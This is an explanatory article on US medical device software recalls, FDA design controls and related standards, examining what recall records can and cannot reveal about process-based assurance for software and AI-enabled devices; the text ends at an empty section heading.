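# What Software-Related Medical Device Recalls Reveal About Process-Based Assurance for AI

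## What are process-based assurance, design controls and recalls?

Medical device software either runs inside a device, like the program that drives an infusion pump, or is a device in its own right, like a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. For decades, regulators have decided whether such software is fit for patients mainly by examining how the manufacturer developed it. They check whether the firm wrote down its requirements, reviewed the design, tested the software and controlled later changes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this work, and its databases supply most of the public evidence on how well the approach performs.

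Some faults reach patients anyway. When a firm then recalls the product, the FDA publishes an entry about the recall, which may involve no more than a software update. Several decades of these entries form a partial record of faults that the required process did not prevent. That record is now also useful for assessing machine learning, because regulators apply much of the same process to devices whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules that a programmer wrote.

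### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Process-based assurance is confidence in a product based on evidence of how a firm developed and controlled it, such as plans, signed requirements, review minutes and change logs. Product evidence is about the finished product, such as test results, mathematical proofs, clinical studies or performance in the field. The two kinds of evidence overlap in practice. A test report is product evidence, but an inspector who checks that the firm planned the test, ran it on the right version and signed the result is examining the process, and does not normally rerun the test.

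Assurance relies on process because of how software goes wrong. A fault is a defect in the product, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it produces in use. Hardware often fails at random. For example, a bearing may wear out in one pump and last for years in the next. Engineers can estimate the failure rate from experience and guard against failures with maintenance or a spare part. IEC 60601-1, the electrical safety standard for medical devices, builds on this idea. It requires a design in which the first failure causes no significant risk, as *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* (Puder, Henle and Sax, 2023) explains.

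Software faults are systematic, meaning that they are built in through specification, design, code or procedure, so they are present in every copy and repeat whenever the same conditions recur. A spare copy of the same program gives no protection because it fails in the same way under the same inputs. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) traces the vast majority of software problems to errors in design and development, since manufacturing software only involves copying it and copies are easy to check. Software does not wear out, and it fails without warning. It also follows different paths for different inputs, so a fault on a rarely used path can stay hidden until long after the product has gone on sale.

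Testing cannot cover all those paths. Suppose a pump calculates its flow from three settings (the drug's concentration, the patient's weight and the ordered dose), each stored as a 16-bit number. That makes 2^48 combinations, about 281 trillion. At a million tests a second, a firm would need almost nine years to test them all, and a fourth setting would raise the figure to roughly 585,000 years. This calculation leaves out the order and timing of a nurse's key presses.

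The FDA concluded that firms should work to prevent software faults throughout development, using testing as one method among several, rather than try to "test quality into" code after writing it. It also concluded that they should control software development even more tightly than hardware development. The FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) claims only that the required steps "increase the likelihood" of a device appropriate for its intended use, and how much they increase it is an empirical question. A firm can also follow every step faithfully while working from a wrong requirement. This is one reason some engineers also want an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

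### One requirement, followed through the design controls

Design controls are the required steps in designing a medical device: planning, inputs, outputs, review, verification, validation and change control. In 1990 Congress authorised the FDA to impose them, and they took effect on 1 June 1997, after FDA studies had linked many earlier recalls to design. They apply to device software in every risk class unless a classification rule specifically exempts it.

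An infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein, might be required to stop delivery if the dose exceeds the prescription. An engineer cannot build that yet. "Dose" could mean the current rate or the total so far. The requirement also lacks a limit for the excess, which is needed because no pump is perfectly accurate, and a deadline for stopping the motor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design Controls* (1999) required firms to have a mechanism for dealing with incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements. The pump's manufacturer might settle on this design input (the figures are invented): if the volume delivered in any 60 minutes exceeds the prescribed volume by more than 5%, stop the motor within one second and sound an alarm.

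Mistakes at this stage can be simple. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides by Tartal, gives the example of a portable device whose weight requirement was 3 lb ± 1 kg. The firm noticed the mixed units and changed the tolerance to one pound.

Design output is what the engineers produce to meet the design input. For the pump, the first output might be a high-level specification for a monitoring routine that counts motor turns and compares the total with the stored prescription. As the FDA describes the process, once the firm has verified that specification against the input, the specification becomes the input for the next, more detailed step, and this repeats until the design is finished.

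At a design review, people from every function concerned examine the work, including at least one person with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. A pharmacist might ask what the monitoring routine does when a doctor lowers the prescription halfway through an infusion. If nobody has considered this, the firm adds a new input and repeats part of the work. In Tartal's example, the reviewers learn that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device, so they add a requirement that it fit a particular emergency bag.

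Verification checks that the design meets its specification. Testers simulate a runaway motor, time how long the pump takes to stop and compare the result with the one-second limit. Validation checks that the device meets users' needs and its intended use. The firm must validate production units or their equivalent under actual or simulated conditions of use, so it might ask nurses to set up the pump in a mock ward. If several of them enter milligrams in a field that expects millilitres, the pump will correctly enforce the wrong limit, and the design will fail validation even though it passed verification.

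After validation the firm translates the design into production specifications and starts selling the pump. Two years later an engineer makes the monitoring routine run less often to save battery power, which may unintentionally make the overdose stop react too late. The regulation required firms to document, verify or validate, review and approve a change before implementing it. Because small local changes can have large effects elsewhere, the FDA also advises firms to analyse how any change affects the whole program and then run regression tests, which check that parts nobody meant to alter still work.

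Each step leaves a record. The table applies the 1999 text of the regulation to the pump.

| Step | Record | What an inspector can read from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Design and development plan | Who had responsibility for the overdose stop, and which groups had to contribute |
| Input | Requirements document with a dated signature | Whether the requirement contains a limit that a test can check, and who accepted it |
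| Output | Specifications, drawings and acceptance criteria, with dated approval | Whether the stop appears in the design, and whether the firm marked it as essential |
| Review | Minutes with the date, the design under review and the participants | Whether someone independent of that stage took part, and what problems came up |
| Verification | Test report with method, date and names | Whether the one-second limit has a test, and its result |
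| Validation | Report on production units in actual or simulated use | Under what conditions the firm tried the pump, and how it performed |
| Change | Change record with tests and approval | Whether approval came before release, and how far the retesting went |

The firm kept or referenced these records in a design history file, which the current rule calls a design and development file. An inspector can see from the file that a test is missing or that an approval is dated after the release. It is harder to judge whether the 5% margin is safe. If the margin is too wide for a premature baby on morphine, the pump remains dangerous even if every record is present, signed and consistent with the others.

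### Three standards and the 2026 US rule

Design controls are one part of a quality management system, which is a firm's set of documented procedures for design, production, complaints and correction. The international standard for these systems in the device industry is ISO 13485, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It requires a firm to establish the procedures, follow them and keep records as proof. Besides design, it covers suppliers, internal audits and senior management reviews.

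Since 2 February 2026, the US regulation has incorporated ISO 13485:2016 by reference. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) presents this as harmonisation with other countries' regulators, and the agency considers the standard substantially similar to the American text it replaced. The design steps are therefore almost unchanged, but the rule now specifically requires risk management. Inspectors may also now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule had exempted, according to the agency's answers to manufacturers in *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Firms certified to ISO 13485 are still subject to FDA inspection. If ISO revises the standard, the US requirement will change only if the FDA amends its own rule.

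ISO 14971 covers risk management. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, adds controls where it is not, and keeps checking those judgements against experience after the device is sold. The standard sets no universal threshold for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer sets the criteria. Controls can cost much more when hazards are found late. The FDA's 1997 guidance describes an X-ray system in which software controlled the exposure. Late in development, risk analysis found several ways the system could overexpose the patient, and the firm had to add an expensive independent timer as a back-up.

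IEC 62304, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers only software. It sets out the activities of a software life cycle, from planning and requirements through architecture, detailed design, coding and testing to release, along with maintenance, risk management, version control and the handling of reported problems. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) treats maintenance as equal in importance to development, because many incidents in the field involve servicing or maintenance, including inappropriate updates. Firms may choose their own development model and document names. Assessors determine compliance by inspecting the required documentation and assessing the firm's activities against it. The standard does not cover validation of the finished device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

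The work the standard requires depends on the software's safety class, as Puder and colleagues summarise. Software belongs in Class A if its errors cannot lead to a hazardous situation, or if other measures keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it belongs in Class B if it could cause a non-serious injury and in Class C if it could cause serious injury or death. The pump's overdose stop would be Class C. Hardware can lower the class, as *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* notes, so a separate mechanical flow limiter might justify less work on the code.

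The class also matters commercially. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, which concerns software for checking a radiotherapy unit, describes a major difference in time and cost between Class A and Class B. When classifying software, a manufacturer must assume that it will fail with a probability of 1, because software faults are systematic and there is no wear-out rate from which to estimate a lower probability.

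The current edition of IEC 62304 is Edition 1.1, which combines the 2006 text with a 2015 amendment. A committee plan from IEC (2026), dated April, gives 2028 as the target for a second edition. In July 2026, the Johner Institute, a medical device regulation consultancy, thought 2029 was more realistic. By then, the working group had dealt with almost 1,500 comments on one draft and decided to circulate another.

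### Device classes, 510(k) clearance and recalls

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, most infusion pumps in Class II and implanted defibrillators in Class III. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. Most Class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, which allows a manufacturer to market a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer submits documentation about its software, but the FDA does not ordinarily inspect the firm's quality system before granting clearance. As a result, an inspector may not see the full design file for many software devices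 until they are in use.

A recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers in violation of the law. Removal means taking the product away from where it is used, while correction means repairing, adjusting, relabelling or inspecting it on the spot. Many software recalls are corrections in which the firm sends hospitals a warning letter and then installs an update. Most recalls are voluntary, meaning the firm acts without a formal order, though sometimes after pressure from the agency. The FDA can order a device recall but seldom does. A firm that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report the action to the FDA within ten working days.

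The FDA then assigns the recall to a class according to the danger:

- Class I: a reasonable probability that use of the product will cause serious harm or death. A pump that runs on past its limit while delivering an opioid would probably belong here.
- Class II: possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm.
- Class III: harm is unlikely.

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes, so a Class III recall is among the least urgent even though a Class III device is among the riskiest.

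Many software fixes never become recalls. A firm may issue an update to improve a product that broke no rule, and Puder and colleagues note that the FDA usually regards routine cybersecurity updates as enhancements. For fixes that are recalls, the public database lists the product, the firm's stated reason, the recall class and a root-cause code (a category of cause, such as "software design"). A separate database holds adverse event reports, which are submitted to the regulator when a device may have been involved in a death, injury or malfunction.

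## What can a recall record show, and what does it hide?

A recall enters the FDA's database only after a series of decisions, most of them made by the manufacturer. A fault never reaches the database if nobody notices it, if the manufacturer attributes a complaint about it to something else, or if the manufacturer repairs the device without treating the repair as a recall.

### From complaint to database entry

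When a hospital complains that a monitor shut down during a procedure, someone has to find out whether the program crashed, the power failed or a member of staff pressed the wrong button. Manufacturers do almost all of this work. In *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The manufacturer had identified the problem in 3,788 of them (96%) and the FDA in 145. In the remaining case, the firm acted at the FDA's formal request. The FDA receives two to four million adverse event reports a year, but at most a few per cent of recalls begin with its own reading of them.

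If the firm decides to correct or remove the device, it must then decide whether it has to tell the FDA. If it concludes that there is no risk to health, the federal rule, eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals*, requires it only to write down its reasons for not reporting and keep them on file, where an FDA inspector may ask to see them. FDA's *Introduction to Medical Device Recalls*, a training module for manufacturers, excludes enhancements and routine servicing from recalls. Enhancements are hard to distinguish from recalls in software because the same download can add a feature and repair a fault. The firm makes the first judgement about what to call it.

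Sometimes the firm does not report a problem. GAO describes a warming blanket for hypothermia patients that overheated and burned people. In a 2023 inspection, an FDA investigator found that the manufacturer had failed to report the burns as the law required and had no proper procedure for doing so. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began that December. Without the inspection, the recall record might have no entry for the blanket.

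Even when a firm does report, the FDA may learn of the fault long after the firm does, because the ten-working-day deadline runs from the start of the correction, not from the day the firm learns of the problem. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report FY2003 to FY2012* (2014) found that in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, the local FDA office heard of a recall an average of 86 to 99 days after the firm realised it needed one. The public entry appeared 234 to 257 days after the firm realised this.

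An FDA recall coordinator enters the report and proposes a recall class. Staff at the agency's device centre then evaluate the health hazard, considering any injuries so far and how serious the harm could be for the people at risk, and decide the class. If they have already classified a recall for essentially the same defect, they may reuse the earlier evaluation. GAO calculated that the average time from the start of a recall to a Class I decision, the classification for the most dangerous recalls, fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024.

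### Who decides the cause

The FDA assigns each recall a single root-cause code, even if a vague requirement and a skipped test both contributed. The code appears in the public entry under "FDA Determined Cause", but the agency depends heavily on the manufacturer for the facts. The reporting rule requires the manufacturer to report the events that prompted the action, any injuries, the number of devices and the planned remedy, but not the root cause, which the manufacturer may not yet know. Two of the FDA's codes, "Under Investigation by the Firm" and "Unknown/Undetermined by the Firm", reflect this dependence.

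The FDA can change the code until it terminates the recall, which it does after confirming that the firm has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. When GAO did its analysis, the agency had terminated only 1,408 of the 3,934 recalls, so almost two-thirds of the codes from those five years were still provisional. Officials told GAO that termination was on the "back burner" because they lacked staff, so some early guesses may stay in place for a long time.

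A public recall record includes the FDA's cause code, the firm's brief stated reason and a description of what the firm told its customers. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Cardiology Hemodynamics* (2025) concerns patient-monitoring software for cardiology. The manufacturer's eleven-word reason is that an update may make the program shut down unexpectedly, as customers had complained. The FDA coded the cause as "software design", although its list of codes also includes "software change control". The entry gives the quantity as four systems but lists distribution to 14 US states and seven other countries. Four systems could not be in 21 places, so at least one field is wrong or "system" has an unusual meaning here.

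FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Xper Flex Cardio* (2018) has the same code but describes a very different problem. On 1,047 heart-monitoring units, a user replaying stored data could accidentally close the control window by pressing Escape. Neither entry shows whether the firm had left out a requirement, misprogrammed a correct one or missed the problem in testing, which someone assessing design controls would want to know. Members of the public can request the firm's report to the FDA, with trade secrets removed, but any fuller investigation normally stays in the firm's own files.

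### The same recalls, counted four ways

*Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) uses these short texts to estimate how often computers were to blame. It starts with 13,413 records from 2006 to 2011. Each recalled product gets its own record, so a firm that puts one bad component in five models may generate five. Merging records with identical reasons left 5,294 recall events. This method is sensible but rough. Two unrelated recalls that used the same stock phrase would merge into one event, while a spelling difference could split one event in two.

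Next, the researchers listed the most frequent nouns and adjectives in the recall reasons and picked out 461 keywords that might indicate a computer failure. They searched for these keywords, read the 4,200 resulting candidates by hand, and kept 1,116. They then searched the product names and the descriptions of the firms' actions for words such as "software" and "upgrade", and found another 94 recalls, all due to software errors, whose stated reasons contained none of the keywords. This brought the total to 1,210 computer-related recalls, which included failures of hardware, batteries, sensors and displays as well as software.

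Software caused 778 of them. Whether that makes it the main problem depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Total | Due to software | Software's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All recall events | 5,294 | 778 | 14.7% |
| Computer-related recall events | 1,210 | 778 | 64.3% |
| Computer-related Class I events | 42 | 14 | 33.3% |
| Devices in computer-related recalls | 12.0 million | about 2.3 million | 19.2% |

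Going by the third row, software recalls were less likely than the others to be in Class I, the most dangerous class. About 1.8% of the software events were Class I, against 6.5% of the remaining computer-related events. The numbers are small, though, and four more Class I software recalls would have raised software's share of that class from 33% to 39%.

The device count is low partly because of the kinds of product involved. Of the recalls that the researchers judged safety-critical, 13 covered 4,415 linear accelerators, which deliver radiotherapy, and 15 covered 945,300 infusion pumps. Counting devices therefore gives the average pump recall about 185 times the weight of the average accelerator recall, even though a single accelerator treats many patients. The device count is a reasonable measure of how much equipment firms had to repair or replace, but a poor measure of how many people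 were at risk.

Counting records instead of events would also be misleading. *Automated Classification of Computer-based Medical Device Recalls*, a follow-up by Alemzadeh, Hoagland and colleagues, describes a surgical instrument that the main system failed to recognise because of a software fault. That recall had one record and covered 11 devices. A recall of insulin pumps with a loose battery contact had five records and covered 7,152 devices. Each recall was one event, but the insulin pump recall counts five times as much by records and 650 times as much by devices. Anyone counting recalls of AI-enabled devices must also choose whether to count events, records or devices, and the published totals conflict.

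The FDA attributed 15.1% of recalls in fiscal years 2008 to 2012 to software in its root-cause codes, close to the 14.7% that Alemzadeh and colleagues obtained from the text of the recall reasons. The periods differ, and similar totals do not prove that both methods identified the same recalls, but the rough size of the software share does not seem to depend much on which method one uses.

### Can the text predict the code?

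If the FDA applied its codes consistently, and the published reasons contained the facts behind them, a computer program should be able to learn to predict the codes from the reasons. Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026), in *RecallRisk-BERT*, tested this on 54,165 product records from November 2002 to October 2025. They trained models to predict the recall class and the root cause from the reason for the recall and the product description, along with the device's product code, regulation number and medical specialty. One model, also called RecallRisk-BERT, combined a language model trained on biomedical text with the other fields and predicted the class and the cause together.

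Atalay and Yigit-Sert first merged the FDA's 43 cause labels into nine groups. The largest, with 28.8% of records, was "Unknown", which includes causes still pending or under investigation and those labelled only "Other". The smallest was "Software", with 0.7%. This is far below the FDA's 15.1% because they put software design under "Design" and only the remaining software causes under "Software". Someone who went by the group's name alone would conclude that software hardly ever causes a recall.

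The researchers scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each category, it combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, then averages the results, giving rare and common categories equal weight. With randomly chosen test records, the best model scored 0.80 for root cause and 0.86 for recall class. When the researchers trained the models only on recalls that began before May 2021 and tested them on later ones, the best scores fell to 0.29 for root cause and 0.49 for recall class. The model that had come first on both tasks in the random test came last on both in this test, with 0.18 for root cause.

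The random test was probably too easy. One recall event often produces several records with nearly the same text, and a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. A model can then score well on test records because they nearly match its training records. Atalay and Yigit-Sert mention this overlap and changes in the kinds of recall over time as possible reasons for the drop, but their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

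The low score on later records has several possible explanations. FDA staff may base the code on details from the firm's investigation that are missing from the public text. They may also apply the codes inconsistently, or differently from one year to the next. Newer recalls are more likely to have a provisional code, which even a careful reader could not predict. Or the models may be poor at rare categories, which macro-F1 weights as heavily as common ones. The experiment does not show which explanation matters most. The first three would make it risky to treat a code as a finding about which step of the development process failed.

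Alemzadeh and colleagues got better results on a simpler question. They trained a program to decide only whether a recall was computer-related, and tested it on recalls from 2012 and 2013, after its training period. It found 93.8% of the computer-related recalls and correctly rejected 95.8% of the others. The task had two categories instead of nine, and the researchers had taken their labels from the recall text itself, whereas the FDA may know things that the text leaves out. So the text seems good enough to show that a computer was involved, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the failure.

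The code also gives little indication of danger. Atalay and Yigit-Sert measured the association between cause and recall class using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two classifications are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other, and found a value of 0.121. In the random test set, 11% of "Design" records were Class I, compared with 1.8% of "Labeling" records and 1.4% of "Software" records. The "Software" figure is not evidence that software faults are mild, because it came from only 70 records and excluded software design.

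### Why a recall count is not a fault rate

Better codes and longer explanations would still leave a more basic problem. Recall records describe only faults that escaped the firm's checks, came to light in use and led to a recall. A simple model (this reference's own, with invented numbers) shows how much this selection can matter. For any type of fault:

recalls = faults introduced × share not caught before release × share discovered in use × share of discoveries that end in recall

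Type A might be a crash, which testers often see and users would almost certainly notice. Type B might be a small error in a calculated dose, which is harder to notice because the screen looks normal and the patient's condition could have many other causes.

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults introduced | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share caught before release | 95% | 20% |
| Faults in devices on the market | 50 | 80 |
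| Share discovered in use | 80% | 25% |
| Faults discovered | 40 | 20 |
| Share of discoveries recalled | 50% | 50% |
| Recalls | 20 | 10 |

The development process already catches 95% of Type A faults but only 20% of Type B. More Type B faults are on the market, and 60 of them remain undiscovered, compared with 10 of Type A. But Type A produces two-thirds of the recalls, so an analyst with only the recall database would probably advise firms to concentrate on Type A. Any ranking of software faults by number of recalls could mislead in the same way, including the early one by Wallace and Kuhn.

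Trends in recall counts are just as ambiguous. If hospitals began checking dose calculations more carefully and discovered 75% of Type B faults instead of 25%, Type B recalls would rise from 10 to 30 even though the number of faults had not changed. Nobody can infer from a recall count alone what share of faults the process caught, either. Type A's 20 recalls could come from a process that stops 95% of faults, or from one that introduces 50 faults and catches none, with the other two shares unchanged.

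Real recalls are more complicated than the model. One recall can cover several faults, and a fault may take years to surface, so a single year's recalls come from many years of development. The factors also affect one another. A fault that injures someone is probably easier to discover and harder for the firm to leave uncorrected. This would make dangerous faults over-represented among recalls, but only if someone connects the injury with the device.

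There is evidence that the last factor varies. Annual recalls rose by 97% between fiscal years 2003 and 2012, from 604 to 1,190. The FDA attributed most of the increase to better reporting by makers of radiology devices and by firms that its inspectors had cited for failing to report or document corrections properly. Without these two groups, the rise was 27%, from 530 to 671. Radiology recalls went from just over 100 a year to about 250 after the FDA held public meetings on radiation safety in 2010 and the national press covered the subject. Some of the firms told the agency they had become more vigilant about reporting.

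The FDA's explanation is plausible for radiology, where the timing fits and the firms supported it. It is less certain for the firms that inspectors had cited. Of those, 97% were also cited for problems with their quality systems, so some of their extra recalls may have come from worse products. The agency was also describing the results of its own efforts. Either way, a near-doubling of recalls does not by itself show that devices became less safe.

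Adverse event reports do not reliably fill this gap, because they do not match the recall records well. For linear accelerators, Alemzadeh and colleagues found 13 safety-critical recalls but only five reports of computer-related malfunctions, and none of injury or death. For implantable defibrillators, they found two such recalls and reports of 293 deaths and more than 14,000 injuries. They warn of inaccuracies and under-reporting, and a report does not establish that the device caused the harm. Many people also depend on implanted defibrillators to survive, so some will die with a device that has a reported problem, whether or not the problem caused their deaths.

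To calculate a failure rate from recalls, a researcher would need to know how many comparable devices were in use and how often people used them. To judge the development process, the researcher would also need to know how many faults manufacturers introduced and how many they caught before release. The recall database contains neither fault count, and the reporting rule does not require manufacturers to report them, so one that fixed 950 faults before release would file the same form as one that fixed none.

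## Did software recalls fall after design controls became compulsory?

Software recalls did not fall after design controls became compulsory. Software accounted for about 6% of US device recalls in the 1980s and about 15% around 2010, and the number of software recalls per year rose roughly eightfold. These figures don't show whether the rule worked, because over the same years manufacturers put software in many more devices, firms faced new requirements to report recalls, and analysts changed how they counted them.

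### How recall studies led to the rule

The FDA's first manufacturing rules for devices took effect in December 1978. They covered how firms made, packed, stored and installed a device, but not how they designed it. In January 1990 the agency published a study of recalls from October 1983 to September 1989. The FDA attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind these recalls to design errors, in products ranging from patient chair lifts to pacemakers, and concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented those errors. The health department's inspector general reached similar conclusions that year. Congress then passed the Safe Medical Devices Act, signed on 28 November 1990, which let the FDA regulate design.

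A later study looked only at software-related recalls, from fiscal years 1983 to 1991. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), design-related errors caused over 90% of the failures, and the error was generally that the firm had not validated the software before routine production.

Nearly every software fault comes from design in the FDA's broad sense, which includes coding, so that 90% is less striking than it looks. "Failure to validate" is also easy to blame in hindsight, since any fault that reaches a hospital has got past whatever validation the firm did. To estimate how many recalls the new controls would prevent, the agency needed to know how often firms that already validated their software still had to recall it, which a breakdown of recalls by cause cannot show.

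The FDA took almost six years to write the rule. It published a proposal in November 1993, received comments from about 280 groups and individuals, circulated a new draft in 1995, received about 175 more comments, and published the final version on 7 October 1996. The design controls took effect on 1 June 1997. Because firms had asked for more time, inspectors spent the first year recording design problems in a separate report that could not lead to a warning letter, provided the firm was taking reasonable steps to comply. Enforcement began on 1 June 1998, a date manufacturers had requested because the European Union's Medical Device Directive became mandatory that month. As a result, many firms faced two large regulatory changes at once.

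### Software's share of recalls

Nobody has measured software's share of recalls consistently since the 1980s, so a long series has to combine several analyses. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn) counts software-related cases among the quality problems that led to recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1991. The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation covers 1992 to 1998 and reports that 79% of the software recalls in that period followed changes to software already on sale. For 1999 to 2005, *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu) cites an analysis by Bliznakov and colleagues. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) sorts every device recall in the FDA's weekly enforcement reports by cause. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* uses the agency's own root-cause codes.

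| Period | Software's share | Software recalls | How the analysts defined them | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 1983–1991 | 6% | 165 of 2,792 | Quality problems related to computer software | Wallace and Kuhn |
| 1992–1998 | 7.7% | 242 of 3,140 | Recalls attributable to software failures | FDA validation guidance |
| 1999–2005 | 11.3% | Share only | Recalls attributable to software failures | Bliznakov and colleagues, cited by Fu |
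| 2006–2011 | 14.7% | 778 of 5,294 | Keyword search of recall texts, then reading by hand | Alemzadeh and colleagues |
| January 2009–May 2011 | 15.1% | 279 of 1,845 | Reading of weekly enforcement reports | Kramer and colleagues |
| Fiscal 2008–2012 | 15.1% | 746 | Three software root-cause codes | FDA |

The last three rows cover roughly the same years, so they don't show three successive increases. A third method also gives about 15%, which makes that level fairly solid for the years around 2010. The earlier rise is less certain because each of the first three periods has only one analysis, and each analysis uses its own definition.

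Software's share of recalls in a single year can also differ widely from the average. The FDA's figures for 2008 to 2012 are 18.3%, 15.4%, 8.9%, 15.8% and 15.5%. The agency's text describes a consistent 15% from 2010 to 2012, but its table shows 8.9% for 2010. Over those three years combined, software accounted for 469 of 3,337 recalls, or 14%.

A more recent figure seems to show a large improvement, but it almost certainly counts each recalled product separately. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 3,715 of 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices (9%) to software. That total is far too high to be a count of recall events. Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, found that about 46,000 recall records for devices of every kind, from 2003 to spring 2022, covered just over 18,000 events.

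Counting products instead of recall events probably makes software's share look smaller, because a recall of a physical device can cover many sizes, as one orthopaedic recall did with 12, while software has none. About a quarter of the records Chen and colleagues used list a cause such as "other" or "under investigation by firm", and excluding them raises software's share to nearly 12%. GAO counted events for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, but its tables sort them by recall class and medical specialty, not by cause. The FDA's 15.1%, now 14 years old, is therefore still the latest dependable figure.

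### Figures that are easy to misread

The widely repeated claim that one-third of recalls involve software comes from the same 1999–2005 analysis as the 11.3% figure. The exact figure is 33.4%, and it counts all recalls of devices that contain software, whatever the fault, as the review *Evidence-based clinical engineering* correctly describes. For example, a pump that contains software would count even if it was recalled for a cracked case.

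Kramer and colleagues' data show how much the definition of a software recall matters. Of their 1,845 recalls, 605 (32.8%) involved a device with a computer in it, but software was the reason for only 279 (15.1%). Comparing the earlier 7.7% with the 33.4% for 1999–2005 would suggest that software recalls had quadrupled, and comparing that 33.4% with the 15.1% for 2009–2011 would suggest that they had then halved.

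Later sources have also misstated the figure. Mobility Engineering's *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects* (2011) stated that one in three medical devices that use software had been recalled because the software failed. The original figure was a share of recalls rather than of devices, and it included recalls for any cause, not just software failure. Chen and colleagues repeated much the same claim in 2025.

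Fu applies the 6% to 1983–1997, probably because Wallace and Kuhn studied software recalls from all those years. But they gave a total for all device recalls only up to 1991, so the 6% covers only 1983–1991. Of their 383 software recalls, 218 came from 1992–1997, which they described as "not quite complete". That is 36 a year, compared with 18 a year before. Applying the 6% through 1997 makes software's share appear flat until the rule arrived and then nearly double. If the FDA's 7.7% is used for 1992–1998 instead, the rise begins before enforcement.

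Wallace and Kuhn also report 11%, 10% and 9% for 1994, 1995 and 1996, but these are each year's share of the 383 software recalls, not software's share of all recalls. A still higher figure, 24% for 2011, alarmed the industry. It came from a chart in an FDA laboratory's annual report, published without an explanation of its sources or meaning, as the consultant David Vogel pointed out in Devices & Diagnostics Letter's *Expert Questions Recall Numbers, Advises Better Testing Procedures* (2012). The FDA's later table gives 15.8% for that year.

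### Why a rising share does not show that the rule failed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 recalls a year before the rule, 60 of them due to software. The rule then halves the number of software recalls per product, which would be a great success, but the number of products with software quadruples and other recalls stay at 940. Software recalls would still double to 120, and their share of all recalls would rise from 6% to 11.3%, which matches the published figure for 1999–2005.

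Software's share of recalls would also be 11.3% if software recalls stayed at 60 and all other recalls fell by half. Design controls apply to hardware too, so they could raise software's share if they worked better on hardware, such as a pump's motor, than on software. The share could also be 11.3% if design controls had no effect.

The amount of software in medical devices grew, though it is hard to say by how much. Fu cites an estimate that by 2006 more than half of the devices on the US market involved software. Wallace and Kuhn, writing around 2001, cited an estimate that the amount of software in consumer products was doubling every two to three years. If software in medical devices grew at anything like that rate, a typical device with software in 2010 had far more code than one in 1990, and so more places for a fault.

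The 1990 Act also led to a rule requiring firms to report corrections and removals, which took effect at almost the same time as design controls. Some software fixes that firms would once have made quietly must have become recalls. The effect of a change in reporting is easiest to see in linear accelerators, whose recalls rose from 8 in 2010 to 65 in 2011, after the public meetings and press coverage of 2010. Most accelerator recalls over the decade were due to software. Software recalls across all devices rose by 123 between those two years, and accelerators could account for up to 57 of that increase, or nearly half.

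Part of that jump may be due to timing, because the FDA's report counts a recall in the year the agency classified it. In Citeline's *CDRH And Industry Action Spurs Largest Annual Device Recall Count*, an FDA official named clearing a backlog, along with better reporting by industry, as a big factor in the 2011 total.

The categories also changed. The FDA's report for 2008 to 2012 uses three software codes: design, change control, and the design of software used in manufacturing. Chen and colleagues found six, including one for software in the use environment. A recall once filed under "device design" might now have a software code, or the reverse.

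The rule was aimed at design, but whether design's share of recalls fell from the 44% of the 1980s depends on what counts as design. The FDA put the share at 36% for fiscal years 2010 to 2012. That figure includes only device design and software design, and leaves out recalls that did not fit any of the report's five broad groups. If the design of components, labels, packaging and manufacturing processes also counts, the same table gives 47%.

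Timing also makes the comparison less clear. Devices stay on sale for years, and between 2004 and 2012 about 10% of each year's recalls affected products that had been on the market for more than 15 years. Many of the devices recalled in 1999–2005 must have been designed before June 1998. But some firms had probably changed their methods early, because they had known since 1990 that design controls were likely.

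Firms may also not have complied with the design-control requirements. For recalls in fiscal years 2010 to 2012, the FDA cited violations of the design-control section 2,498 times, more than any other part of the regulation. If firms skipped required steps, the recalls show a failure of compliance or enforcement, and the steps themselves might be sound. But the FDA names a violation for every recall after the fault is known, so some of these citations may mean little more than that the design was faulty.

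### Devices with and without software

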